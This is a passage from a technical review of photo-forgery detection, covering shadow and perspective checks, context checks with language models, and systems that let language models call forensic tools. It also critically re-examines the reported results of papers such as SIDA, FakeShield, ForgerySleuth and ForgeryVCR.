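where x is the unknown position of the light and s, the slack, measures how far that boundary would have to move. A standard method called linear programming finds the x that needs the least total slack. If the total is zero, one light can explain all the shadows. The program repeats the calculation with the wedges reversed, in case the light is behind the camera, and if both versions fail it searches for a small set of shadows that conflict.

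A single wedge is weak evidence. In simulations, the median probability that a randomly placed light satisfied the constraints was 73 percent for one constraint, 10 percent for five and 1 percent for twenty. Kee and colleagues also simulated about a million composites in which some objects were lit from a different direction than the rest. With 10 constraints, the method caught 80 percent of the forgeries only when the two light directions differed by at least 100 degrees. That threshold fell to 35 degrees with 20 constraints and to 10 degrees with 50. The method raised no false alarms because a correctly drawn wedge always contains the true light, but an analyst may draw a wedge incorrectly on a real photo.

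Wide wedges also let some forgeries through. In one test photo, Kee and colleagues rotated an apple but left its shadow unchanged, and the shadow still passed. In another, they slid a toy robot's shadow along the rays of light, which distorted it without creating a conflict.

The manual work is a drawback. Five people with some experience of photo editing learned the method in an hour, and all of them then analysed a forged photo successfully, in 30 minutes on average, though one had used an invalid constraint. At that speed, a newsroom would need 500 hours to check 1,000 incoming photos, so the method suits disputed pictures better than routine screening. But an editor who doubts the result can check something specific, such as whether a wedge covers the coat, which is a much clearer question than whether the shadow looks right.

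### The DALL-E 2 studies of 2022

These methods date from when forgers worked mainly with real photos. Image generators produce a scene without any explicit model of its geometry or light, so the same methods might expose their images too. In 2022, Farid examined DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's newest generator.

In the perspective study, Farid generated 25 images of kitchens with tiled floors. In the examples he analysed in detail, the lines between the tiles met within a few pixels of a single point. The edges of the worktop, which ran parallel to the tiles, met somewhere else, and the same pattern appeared in all 25 kitchens. He also generated 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement. The shadows looked plausible, but they weren't consistent with a single light in any picture. Another 25 pictures showed a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a mirror, and all but three were obviously wrong.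 Farid concluded that perspective in these images was mostly right within an object or surface but wrong across the scene.

The lighting study used concrete garden spheres, because it is easy to calculate which way each point on a sphere faces. Farid described the light on each sphere with nine numbers. He took the median of each number over 50 generated pictures and over 50 photographs, and the two sets of medians agreed well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). He then compared pairs of spheres within ten generated pictures, where the light should be the same on both. The R² was between 0.54 and 0.69, depending on which of the nine numbers he compared.

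The lighting result is weaker evidence than the one on perspective. Medians over 50 pictures average out measurement errors, but single pairs of spheres do not, so the pairs should have a lower R². Farid also had no photographs of several real spheres to show how closely such pairs normally agree. Both studies are now dated. Farid expected that larger generators might learn perspective fully, and neither study shows how often the editors of 2026 still break these rules.

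### Classifiers that receive only geometry

Farid drew his lines by hand, which is impractical for thousands of images. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the idea and tried to rule out pixel traces as a clue. They collected 400,000 indoor and 125,000 outdoor photos, captioned each one with software, and used image generators to make a matching picture from each caption. Their main generator was Kandinsky 3.

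Sarkar and colleagues then trained an ordinary network on the pixels to separate photos from generated pictures. It was right 97.4 percent of the time on indoor scenes. They set aside the images on which this network did no better than chance, and those it misclassified. The first group contained only 13,840 of the 315,000 generated indoor pictures in the test set. If another classifier could still recognise these pictures, it was probably using something the pixel network had missed.

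Three further classifiers received no pixels at all:

- One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, as black-and-white masks.
- One received a perspective field, a map that estimates for every pixel which way is up and how far the line of sight tilts from the horizontal.
- One received the straight lines that a line detector had found in the picture.

In the main tests, on pictures from Kandinsky 3, the three classifiers' AUC ranged from 72 to 97 percent. On the images where the pixel network did no better than chance, the best results were 82 percent indoors, using straight lines, and 84 percent outdoors, using the perspective field. The classifiers also complemented each other. On uncertain indoor pictures from another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, the shadow classifier caught about 65 percent and each of the other two about 87 percent, and all three missed only 2.2 percent.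 However, calling a picture fake whenever any of the three flags it also produces more false alarms, which makes that last figure less impressive.

It is less certain what the classifiers learned. Simple statistics, such as the number of lines, their average length and the number of shadows, separated photos from generated pictures with an AUC of 58 to 75 percent, but none of these differences is an error of geometry. The outdoor photos also came largely from collections of street and driving scenes, where the camera tends to have a similar height and angle. A perspective field records the angle, so a classifier could have used it to recognize the photos. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this by testing on 1,000 recent photos from social media and other sites, and the classifiers still worked for most generators. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the verdict often highlighted shadows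 that did point in different directions, though in some pictures Sarkar and colleagues found the supposed error hard to confirm.

The choice of images also limits the results. The generators date from 2023, and results transferred poorly to one of them, DeepFloyd. The test images were also wholly generated, while most forgeries start from a real photo. In the street photo, the buildings and kerbs would have correct perspective because a camera recorded them, and a score for the whole picture could easily miss one wrong shadow. Sarkar and colleagues show a few composites with misdirected shadows that their shadow classifier flagged, but they give no error rate for such images.

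Any system that learns physics from examples may learn shortcuts instead, because making the examples can leave unintended clues. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026), a benchmark of physical errors, lists a likely shortcut for each type of error. For example, a model may recognise a misdirected shadow by the seam around it, and a missing shadow by the smoothing left where it was removed. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026), which tests how language models read shadows, used an image editor to redraw every rotated shadow, so that models couldn't rely on the edges that simple rotation would damage.

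### Reconstructed depth as extra evidence

*When 2D Cues Fail* (Yu, Ma and Guo, 2026) presents GFrame, a newer localizer that receives a rough 3D reconstruction of the scene along with the colour image and doesn't test any rule explicitly. A separate network, MoGe-2, estimates each pixel's distance from the camera and the direction each surface faces. If the added man seems to stand two metres in front of the pavement under his feet, that mismatch may reveal the forgery even though his edges blend in perfectly.

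Reconstructing geometry from a single photo is unreliable, and forgery makes it harder. GFrame therefore calculates three indicators of where to trust the geometry. Distance should change smoothly from pixel to pixel, surface-direction vectors should have a length of 1, and the surface directions implied by the distances should match those estimated separately. A learned gate uses these indicators to control how much geometry is added to the colour features in each part of the image.

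In the table, familiar collections are those that supplied training images or closely resemble them. The figures are average F1 in percent:

| Version of GFrame | Three familiar collections | Five unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| Colour and distance only | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| Colour and surface direction only | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| Without geometry | 55.3 | 44.9 |

Geometry added about four points in both cases, and on unfamiliar images either kind alone did slightly better than both together. Some of the gain may come from the clear object outlines in a distance map rather than from detecting impossible scenes. These outlines help to draw a precise boundary around any pasted object, even one that fits the scene.

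GFrame outperformed the other localizers, but by less than the published averages suggest, because those averages include one easy collection for GFrame and omit it for the others. Across all five unfamiliar collections, GFrame averaged 49.0 percent and the next best, IML-ViT, about 39.1 percent. All the networks were trained on only about 5,600 images, which may have been too few for some of them. TruFor averaged about 17 percent under these conditions.

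GFrame's results on processed images are mixed. On CASIAv1, the strongest random noise lowered its F1 only from 62.7 to 54.8 percent, while the next best network fell to 25.4 percent. GFrame also led on images shared through Facebook, WeChat, Weibo and WhatsApp, averaging 54.6 percent against 47.2 percent for the next best network. However, heavy JPEG compression cut its score to 22.5 percent, below IML-ViT's 28.4 percent. Compression leaves the perspective in an image intact, but a network that combines geometry with colour features isn't necessarily as robust.

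### Scenes without usable geometry, and forgers who know the rules

Many pictures contain nothing that physical checks can measure. A street photographed on a cloudy day has no sharp shadows. Its kerbs and façades still have vanishing points, but a person has no straight edges to compare with them. Indoors, several lamps may light different parts of a room, and an analyst can then compare only objects lit by the same lamp. Some edits, such as changing a number plate or a newspaper headline, don't affect the geometry. Physical checks can't replace analysis of pixel traces in these cases, and consistent shadows don't prove that a photo is authentic.

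A forger can also run the same calculation. Kee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-informed forger could make every shadow consistent, and they suggest combining their check with other estimates of the light. Software is making this easier. *Embedding Physical Reasoning into Diffusion-Based Shadow Generation Under the Sun and Sky* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that adds shadows to objects pasted into outdoor photos. It estimates the shape of the scene and the direction of the sun, calculates a rough shadow from them and refines it into a realistic one. Its error in the brightness and colour of shadow regions was 23 percent lower than the best earlier method's. *Chroma Clues* (2026), which looks for traces in colour statistics instead, predicts that visible flaws will gradually disappear because generators are built to achieve high image quality, which such flaws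 reduce.

*VSDiffusion* (Li and Zhang, 2026) still describes consistent shadows in complex scenes as difficult to produce, because a single picture rarely contains enough information to determine a shadow's exact shape. Hu and colleagues' generator attaches a confidence score to its estimate of the sun's direction for a similar reason. A shadow that is 10 degrees off may look perfect to a viewer, but in simulations by Kee and colleagues, 50 constraints were enough to detect most errors of that size.

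## The case for checking objects and context with language models

A forged image can obey the laws of optics and still show something implausible, such as a man dressed for the wrong season, a door with hinges on both sides, a bus waiting on the wrong side of the road, or bare trees at a summer festival. To notice these errors, a viewer has to know how things are built, where they belong or what an event looked like. Supporters of this approach argue that language models have learned much of this from their training data and can apply it to cases that no programmer foresaw.

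### DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme

The idea predates the language models now used for it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set it out in *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), which announced a programme called Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor. DARPA acknowledged that statistical methods had exposed some forgeries, but considered them insufficient against the rapid progress of editing software. However, that software learned from thousands of examples and was prone to errors of meaning. The programme's page, *SemaFor*, gives the example of mismatched earrings on faces made by generative adversarial networks, then a leading type of image generator. Such a mismatch can occur even when each earring looks perfect by itself.

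DARPA saw this as an advantage for defenders, who need to find only one mistake, while a falsifier has to get every such detail right. Besides detection, SemaFor covered attribution, which infers where a piece of media came from, and characterization, which judges whether someone made it for a malicious purpose. The programme ended in September 2024. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the Digital Safety Research Institute then took over its open competition for detectors of AI-generated images.

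The asymmetry also leads to false alarms, because authentic photos contain oddities too, such as earrings mismatched on purpose. If a detector runs 20 independent checks and each one wrongly flags 2 percent of authentic photos, at least one check will flag 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, of them. The asymmetry is also smaller for edited photos than for generated ones, because the forger of the street photo only has to get the man right, while someone who generates a whole street has to get every shopfront right.

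### Size, support and pose

Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022), in *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, turned part of this everyday knowledge into a test. They defined a scene's plausibility as the probability of encountering it in the real physical world. Starting from 65 computer models of furnished rooms, they rendered about 36,000 images. In the implausible ones, they had changed between one and five objects in one of six ways:

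| Property | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Raised the object by one to two times its largest dimension | A desk in mid-air |
| Solidity | Sank it by a third to two thirds of its height | Two objects that intersect |
| Size | Shrank it to 30–50 percent or enlarged it two to three times | A huge cup on a dining table |
| Pose | Rotated it at random | A chair upside down |
| Location | Moved it to a different surface | A dinner plate on the floor |
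| Direction | Turned it by about 180 degrees | A monitor that faces away from the chair |

Only the changes to support and solidity make a scene impossible. The others make it unlikely, and some have ordinary explanations. A plate may be on the floor, for example, because someone put it there for the cat.

The changes hardly affected the general appearance of the images. Nachmias and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. The distance was about 39 both between plausible and implausible images and between two sets of plausible images. It therefore did not capture errors that people saw easily. Paid volunteers told plausible from implausible scenes with 92 percent accuracy, although the researchers had to discard about 70 percent of the answers for failing an attention check. The volunteers were less accurate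 at naming the type of error, scoring between 56 and 80 percent depending on the type.

Neural networks did much worse. Two standard image classifiers reached 69 and 67 percent, where guessing would give 50. A network designed to recognise objects in unusual surroundings reached 77 percent, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers told it where the altered objects were. All three were trained on only 55 rooms and tested on ten new ones, so they had little opportunity to learn what rooms are usually like. Language models could supply that knowledge, but this 2022 study came too early to show whether current ones do so reliably.

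### Objects in the wrong place

Real photos rarely show misplaced objects, such as a refrigerator on a beach, so a model has few natural examples to learn from. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, created such examples by editing photos from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. They used an image generator to replace one object in each photo with another of a randomly chosen kind. The resulting dataset, COinCO, contains 97,722 images.

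Three vision-language models then classified each new object as fitting the scene or not, based on its location, its size and the other objects present. Yang and colleagues kept a label only when all three models agreed. That left 73,929 labelled images, and the new object was out of place in 88 percent of them. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 95.1 percent of a sample of 1,000. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a similar collection of 18,395 images, instead grades its replacement objects as having low, medium or high relatedness to the scene.

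COinCO provides some evidence that simple rules can't capture context. Yang and colleagues tried to predict which of 80 kinds of object had originally occupied the altered region. Ranking the kinds by how often they appear with the other objects in the photo gave the right answer 1.5 percent of the time, barely more than the 1.25 percent expected from guessing. A small network that used the whole scene was right 16.3 percent of the time, and it identified the broader group, such as animals or vehicles, in 35.1 percent of cases. Context therefore contains information that these counts don't capture. But even for this network, the scene usually left several objects possible, so a forger has plenty of choices that would fit.

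The researchers also trained three small language models, each to judge one of the criteria. They tested them on 2,000 unaltered COCO photos, in which the correct answer is always that the object fits. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 52.6 | 83.2 |
| Location | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Company of other objects | 89.0 | 87.0 |

Yang and colleagues take these results as proof that the models learned about context rather than the marks that inpainting leaves. The test can't prove this, because a model that reacted only to those marks would also find nothing wrong with unaltered photos. The training data supports their claim better. Every training image was inpainted, half of them with objects that fitted, so the mere presence of inpainting marks couldn't separate the two halves.

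The same figures show how often a context check raises false alarms. After training, the size model still objected to 16.8 percent of authentic objects. A detector that flagged an object whenever any of the three models objected would have a high false alarm rate, because one model's mistake would be enough to flag an authentic object. It would wrongly flag at least 16.8 percent of authentic objects, and about 34 percent if the models' errors were independent.

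A gentler way to use context is to let it adjust the output of a trace detector. Yang and colleagues multiplied the detector's score by five, up to a maximum of 1, wherever a language model had flagged an object:

new score = min(5 × old score, 1)

Suppose a trace detector gives the pixels of the added man a score of 0.15. If a language model flags him as out of place, the score rises to 0.75 and passes the usual threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.05 would rise only to 0.25, so context alone can't push a region past the threshold when the trace detector found almost nothing there. The language model considered only size and location. If a photo contains just an apple and a traffic light, the combination is odd, but it doesn't show which object someone added.

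This adjustment improved several existing localizers without further training. Yang and colleagues argue that a mistaken flag does little harm because it only strengthens what the trace detector has already found, but that includes the detector's mistakes. A wrongly flagged authentic umbrella with a score of 0.15 would also rise to 0.75. COinCO is also an unusually favourable test for a context check, since most of its inserted objects are out of place by design.

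### Pictures and their captions

News photos usually come with text, which a detector can also compare with the picture. If a caption dated the street photo to the January sales, the man's coat would be normal and everyone else's short sleeves would be suspicious.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, present a dataset of 704,456 image-text pairs from five news outlets. Each forged pair has a changed or swapped face, a replaced background, a fully generated image, rewritten text, or changes to both image and text. Every pair, authentic or forged, has a short written explanation of why it is classified that way.

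Their detector, REFORM, has two output branches. One gives the verdict, the type of manipulation and the coordinates of the altered region, and the other writes a rationale. Training had three stages:

1. The rationale branch learned to reproduce the written rationales.
2. Both branches trained together, with a penalty if their internal representations differed too much.
3. The system generated several answers to each question and received rewards for correct verdicts, accurate regions and the right format. It received a further reward if a small text classifier, reading only the rationale, inferred the same type of manipulation as the verdict.

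After training on articles from the *New York Times*, REFORM averaged 88.2 percent accuracy across the five outlets, compared with 85.9 percent for the best earlier detector. Most of its improvement came from learning to write rationales, which raised accuracy from 84.9 to 87.8 percent. But the finished system doesn't use the written rationale to reach its verdict, so readers can't rely on the rationale to explain the verdict. Users can switch off the rationale branch, which makes the system about 13 times faster and leaves every verdict unchanged.

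The claim that REFORM generalizes well to unfamiliar forgeries is less secure. On MMFakeBench, which contains types of manipulation absent from REFORM's training, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 74.9 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the best language model in their table. Yet REFORM's accuracy was only 64.7 percent, below the roughly 70 percent that a detector would reach by calling every pair fake. The two F1 scores also do not appear to be comparable. REFORM's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if its F1 covers the fake pairs alone, while the other models' scores average both classes. Averaged over both classes, REFORM's F1 would be about 58 percent, still the highest but by a much smaller margin.

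Caption checks also test for something slightly different from forgery. A conflict between picture and caption proves only that one of them is wrong. An old photo of a flood captioned with a new date is misinformation, but nobody has altered the image.

### From a photo to a verdict, an outline and an explanation

A chatbot can comment on a suspicious photo, but it can't normally draw a precise outline around the edited region. In late 2024, several research groups connected language models to components that can. SIDA, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SIDA*, is a clear example of the design. It starts from LISA, a language model that can already outline objects described in words, and works as follows:

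1. The language model receives the encoded photo together with a question, which asks whether the photo is real, fully synthetic or tampered.
2. The model's vocabulary contains two artificial words, called special tokens. One stands for detection and the other for segmentation.
3. At the detection token, the model computes a list of numbers that summarises what it has gathered about the photo. A small classifier converts this list into three scores. If these are 0.5 for real, 0.2 for synthetic and 2.3 for tampered, the standard conversion gives a 78 percent probability of tampering.
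4. If the verdict is "tampered", an attention step combines the numbers at the detection token with those at the segmentation token. A separate network uses the result, along with detailed features of the photo, to draw the outline.
5. The language model describes the evidence in words.

In this design, a classifier produces the verdict from numbers, not from the written explanation. SIDA also learned the two tasks in separate stages. Huang and colleagues first trained it to detect and outline forgeries, using SID-Set, their collection of 300,000 images. Only then did they train it to write explanations, which they had for just 3,000 images. SIDA's explanation could therefore mention a man's heavy coat when its verdict actually depends on noise in the pixels.

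*FakeShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the text a larger role. A classifier first guesses whether the photo involves Photoshop, a face forgery or an AI edit. It adds this guess to the question as a "domain tag", because different kinds of forgery leave different evidence. The language model then writes its verdict and explanation. A second component takes that explanation and the photo and produces a segmentation token, which specifies what SAM, a general-purpose outlining model, should outline. A wrong explanation can therefore lead to a wrong outline.

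### Adding a trace encoder or a finished outline

General language models also flag errors that aren't there. In *ForgerySleuth*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show a picture of a person with a dog's head who is holding a fish. Two general-purpose models flagged the head but also flagged the unaltered fish as suspicious. The researchers attribute such mistakes to overthinking and a lack of low-level evidence.

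Their own system, ForgerySleuth, adds an encoder for pixel traces that, like one branch of MVSS-Net, uses filters to suppress the content of the image. The network that draws the outline compares the language model's segmentation token first with these traces, then with ordinary image features. The written explanation follows what Sun and colleagues call a chain of clues. It moves from content that defies common sense to visible defects, such as rough edges or inconsistent light, and then to differences in colour and texture. Content provides the "doubts" and the lower-level clues provide the "evidence", which is sensible because odd scenes are often real.

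However, the explanation's statements about pixel evidence don't report what the trace encoder found. The encoder sends its output to the network that draws the outline, and the language model that writes the text never receives it.

*ForgeryGPT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order and draws the outline first. Its localizer, which builds on CLIP, compares each patch of the photo with two learned phrases. These begin roughly like "a photo of a pristine" and "a photo of a forged" and end with an artificial word in place of an object's name. This is meant to stop the localizer from associating forgery with particular objects, such as the pasted birds that misled earlier networks. A second encoder, trained on forgeries, adds finer detail. Another component converts the finished outline into tokens, which the language model receives along with the photo and the user's question.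 Users can then ask follow-up questions, such as which object was added.

The added components account for much of both systems' performance. Without information from the outline, ForgeryGPT's average detection accuracy fell from 80.4 to 68.0 percent. Sun and colleagues removed the trace encoder from ForgerySleuth, which changed its F1 scores, in percent, as follows. COCOGlide is a set of 512 photos with AI-inpainted objects.

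| Version | CASIAv1 | NIST16 | COCOGlide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ForgerySleuth | 80.4 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| Without the trace encoder | 63.7 | 32.3 | 39.5 |
| TruFor, for comparison | 73.7 | 39.9 | 52.3 |

ForgerySleuth beat TruFor on all three sets, but lost on all three without its trace encoder. The language model's knowledge of the world may have contributed to the full system's lead, but it wasn't enough to locate these forgeries by itself.

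### Explanations written by a model that knows the answer

To learn to explain its verdicts, a detector needs thousands of examples with good explanations. Paying forensic experts to write them all is too expensive, so most researchers have another language model write them, usually after telling it the correct verdict.

For FakeShield, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the outline of the edited region and asked it to describe the evidence. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o for SIDA, with a different prompt for each of the three image classes. Zhang and colleagues supplied the location of the edited region and the names of the objects in it. For ForgerySleuth, the prompt highlighted the region, named the type of edit and instructed GPT-4o to assume it had detected the manipulation itself. Wang and colleagues used InternVL3.5 instead and gave it the correct label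 for each pair.

This asks the model to justify a given answer instead of detecting the forgery. A model that has been told the man in the street photo is fake can always comment on the edge of his sleeve or the sharpness of his face, whether or not an uninformed viewer could have noticed anything there. A detector trained on such texts learns how a forensic explanation sounds, but not necessarily how to find the evidence.

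Huang and colleagues chose the generator FLUX for the synthetic images in SID-Set after five human experts reviewed 1,000 pictures from each candidate and could not tell those from FLUX from real photos. They still had GPT-4o explain why 1,000 such images were synthetic. Some of these explanations may be correct, since a model could detect details that people miss. But the explanations are hard for experts to check if they can't see the difference themselves.

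Researchers do try to catch invented evidence. Experts reviewed GPT-4o's drafts for ForgerySleuth, discarding vague ones and correcting errors, which left 2,370 usable examples from 4,000 images. Sun and colleagues then trained another model on part of this set, and it wrote explanations for 50,000 more images. For Wang and colleagues, human reviewers examined 350 rationales and found that they mentioned 83.7 percent of the true visual evidence and 82.2 percent of the true textual evidence. That is a good result, but it doesn't measure how much false evidence the rationales also contained.

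The quality of the explanations seems to have had little influence on the verdicts and outlines. When Wang and colleagues replaced InternVL3.5 with a model about a tenth of its size, REFORM's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues found that a final round of training on expert-revised explanations raised the score for ForgerySleuth's text from 8.7 to 9.5 out of 10, but changed the F1 of its outlines by less than one point on each of three test sets. The text scores came from GPT-4 and may be biased towards explanations in the style of GPT-4o, a related model.

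### Reported gains over trace detectors

All four papers report better results than detectors without a language model. The table compares three of the systems with their strongest such competitor, in percent:

| System and test | Measure | System | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA on SID-Set | Detection accuracy | 93.5 | 92.1 (Gram-Net) |
| SIDA on SID-Set | IoU | 43.8 | 35.7 (PSCC-Net) |
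| ForgerySleuth, average of five sets | F1 | 69.9 | 63.2 (UnionFormer) |
| ForgeryGPT, average of eight sets | F1 | 48.7 | 46.6 (DiffForensics) |

In detection, SIDA only slightly outperformed Gram-Net, a 2020 detector of texture statistics. This is the fairest comparison because Huang and colleagues retrained Gram-Net on the same images as SIDA. Gram-Net had scored only 54.8 percent before retraining, so most of a language model's apparent advantage over an older detector can come from newer training data. In localization, SIDA had a larger lead over PSCC-Net, which was also trained on SID-Set.

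ForgeryGPT's lead is smaller than its paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 of 53.6 percent, but the eight scores in the same row average 48.7 percent. Their average AUC is also too high. It should be 84.9 percent, which is below the 86.2 percent of DiffForensics, a localizer built on an image generator.

Xu and colleagues report that FakeShield outperformed retrained trace detectors on several kinds of forgery. They give its detection accuracy on AI edits as 98 percent in one place and 93 percent in another. But its outlines of those edits had an IoU of only 18 percent, so it often detected an AI edit without locating it.

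The papers also claim that language models make detectors more robust. Sun and colleagues argue that ForgerySleuth withstands compression and noise because it recognises errors of meaning, but their measurements on NIST16 don't support this explanation. Strong JPEG compression lowered ForgerySleuth's AUC by 1.4 points and UnionFormer's by only 0.2. Strong noise lowered ForgerySleuth's by 8.4 points and UnionFormer's by 7.6. ForgerySleuth stayed ahead in both cases because it had started ahead. Moderate compression lowered SIDA's detection accuracy by about four points, even though SIDA had never trained on compressed copies. Huang and colleagues didn't test its competitors the same way.

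The most direct evidence on explanations comes from a small study of ForgeryGPT. Five people looked at 100 forged photos and recognised 74 percent as fake. After reading ForgeryGPT's explanations, they changed their minds about 81 percent of the photos they had missed. This shows that the explanations are persuasive, but persuasiveness is only useful if the explanations are also right. The study included no authentic photos, so a system that confidently called every picture forged might have done just as well.

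The approach can achieve higher scores than these. The systems use language models that have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are now several generations old. A detector by Guo and colleagues has since outperformed SIDA on SID-Set, and Zhang and colleagues found that FakeShield and SIDA both performed much worse than ForgeryGPT and DiffForensics when all four were trained on the same data.

### Forgeries that contradict nothing

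A careful forger can avoid errors of context, for instance by dressing an added man to suit the scene. A changed number plate or headline can fit its context too, and physical checks can't catch it either. Such edits can completely change what a photo seems to prove, yet even a model with perfect knowledge of the world would find no contradiction in them.

Forgers may not even need to be careful, because inpainting software increasingly produces objects that fit the scene. When Yang and colleagues compared inpainting models for COinCO, they found that stronger ones, such as FLUX and Qwen Image, were less likely to produce objects that didn't fit, so they had to use an older model to get enough misplaced objects. Many forgeries in SID-Set also fit their scenes, because they replace an object with a similar one, for example by putting a dog on a table in place of a cat.

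Yang and colleagues reply that out-of-place objects are not rare in real forgeries, especially when someone has inserted an object into an existing photo. This is plausible for hurried or careless work, but they give no count, and COinCO can't provide one because its makers chose the objects at random. A more general reply is DARPA's asymmetry, since the forger has to get every detail right. For example, a T-shirt that suits the weather may still carry the logo of a team that didn't exist at the time of the photo.

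This reply is strongest when a forgery is presented as showing something specific. If the added man is a well-known minister and the caption gives a date and place, the picture has to be consistent with his diary, his haircut that month and every other photo of the street from that day. A language model with access to such information could find a contradiction that examining pixels or shadows would not reveal. There may be nothing to look up if the man is an ordinary stranger.

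## The case for giving language models forensic tools

If the man added to the street photo is an ordinary stranger in suitable clothes, knowledge of the world may not expose him, but software can still measure the noise in his pixels. Human examiners combine both kinds of evidence by looking a photo over, forming a suspicion and then running measuring programs on it. Supporters of this fourth approach want language models to work the same way. They argue that these models barely detect pixel traces and that nobody can describe a noise pattern well in words, so the model should run the programs, receive the results as pictures and weigh them together with evidence from the scene.

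### Why text about invisible traces goes wrong

A model that has to explain in words why a photo is forged, but can't perceive the trace, tends to write about something it can perceive, such as an innocent shadow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeryVCR*, see this as the main weakness of systems such as FakeShield and SIDA. To test the idea, they trained four versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. Two versions could call forensic tools, and two wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives averages over eight test sets, in percent:

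| Tools | Written reasoning | Detection accuracy | Localization IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.6 | 43.6 |
| No | Yes | 72.2 | 41.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 77.1 | 52.5 |
| Yes | No | 82.6 | 53.1 |

Written reasoning lowered accuracy with or without tools, but the training texts may be at fault. A larger model wrote them after seeing the edited region marked in red, with instructions never to mention the marking. For examples with several tools, it also had to confirm that each map showed the forged object as anomalous. A model trained on such texts learns that the maps always agree, whatever they look like. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of training text than against written reasoning in general.

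Wang and colleagues also had another language model check the reasoning of the version that used both tools and text. It flagged 9,881 of 25,588 answers for describing things that weren't there or contradicting their own verdict. On those images, the version without text was right 61.4 percent of the time, and the version with text 51.1 percent. The version without text corrected 35.2 percent of the flagged verdicts, so it must also have changed about 25 percent from right to wrong. The comparison favours the version without text, because it includes only images on which the other version's reasoning was flagged.

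### Traces as pictures

ForgeryVCR, the version without written reasoning, has four tools. The simplest is error level analysis, which resaves the picture as a JPEG and shows how much each area changes. Suppose the street photo was a JPEG with a step of 10, and the forger pasted in the man and saved the result without compression. If the tool resaves it with a step of 10, the pavement's coefficients hardly change because they are already multiples of 10, while a coefficient of 37 in the man's coat becomes 40. The tool displays larger changes as brighter areas, so the man stands out. In practice, the steps rarely match this closely, and leaves or gravel also look bright because fine textures lose more detail.

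A second tool is Noiseprint++, the noise pattern from TruFor. A third uses the Fourier transform, which separates coarse from fine detail, to reveal the regular patterns that resizing leaves. The fourth crops a suspicious region and shows it at its original resolution.

The evidence has to be visible to the model's encoder, which rules out some good forensic methods. Wang and colleagues tried a map of JPEG coefficients, the kind of data that CAT-Net reads, but the map was almost black. A map of the camera's colour interpolation looked like static, which the encoder could mistake for foliage.

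To decide how many tools they needed, they trained a separate model for each one and counted an image as solved if at least one model classified it correctly. The four chosen tools solved 87.8 percent of the images, and adding five more raised this only to 88.4 percent. This supports leaving out the other five, but it's weak evidence that the four complement each other. Under the same rule, four independent classifiers that are each right 60 percent of the time would solve 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 percent.

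### Learning when to call a tool

ForgeryVCR's training teaches it which tool suits which image:

1. On each training image, Wang and colleagues compare the single-tool models with one that has no tools. A tool counts as useful if its model scores higher than the tool-free one and above 0.5. The score is the IoU for forged images and the probability of the correct answer for authentic ones.
2. They discard images on which every model fails, including about 22 percent of the forged ones.
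3. They turn the rest into 34,053 worked examples. Some answer directly, some use one helpful tool, and some use several, starting with the most helpful. The language model learns to imitate them.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers to each question and learns from the reward each one earns.

The reward is

reward = 1.0 × verdict + 2.0 × overlap + 0.5 × tool bonus

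The verdict term is 1 for a correct verdict, but a verdict of "fake" counts only if the model also draws a box. The overlap is the IoU of the predicted and true boxes. On a forged photo, the model receives the 0.5 bonus if it calls a tool and the overlap exceeds 0.5. If it calls a tool and boxes the added man with an overlap of 0.7, its reward is 1 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 2.9, compared with 2.4 for the same box without a tool call.

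Wang and colleagues describe the bonus as a way to discourage needless tool calls, but the formula always rewards making at least one. Even on an authentic photo, a correct verdict earns 1.5 with a tool and 1.0 without. Further calls earn nothing, which may be why the model made fewer of them as training went on. Without the bonus, however, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 73.4 percent, below that of the model with no tools.

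Wang and colleagues compared the finished system with eight others, all retrained on the same images. Across nine test sets, ForgeryVCR's outlines had an average IoU of 33.8 percent, compared with 29.3 percent for the best competitors, SIDA and a trace localizer called CoDE. ForgeryVCR also led in detection, with 82.4 percent accuracy against TruFor's 74.9, but this lead is harder to interpret because a single pixel above the threshold was enough for a trace localizer's result to count as "forged", which makes false alarms more likely. TruFor remained far better on DSO-1, the set of group photos on which shading analysis had failed, with an IoU of 79.1 percent against ForgeryVCR's 51.5.

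### One pass over the street photo

Suppose the man comes from another camera's photo and wears his heavy coat. A pass through a system like ForgeryVCR might go as follows:

1. The model examines the whole photo and notices the coat, which isn't enough for a verdict.
2. It calls error level analysis. The map is bright over the man, but also over a tree behind him.
3. It calls Noiseprint++. The pavement and the tree now share one pattern, and the man has another. The tree was bright only because of its leaves.
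4. It crops the area around the man and finds an unnaturally sharp edge along one sleeve.
5. It answers "fake" and gives the coordinates of a box. SAM 2, a newer version of FakeShield's outlining model, traces the man inside the box.

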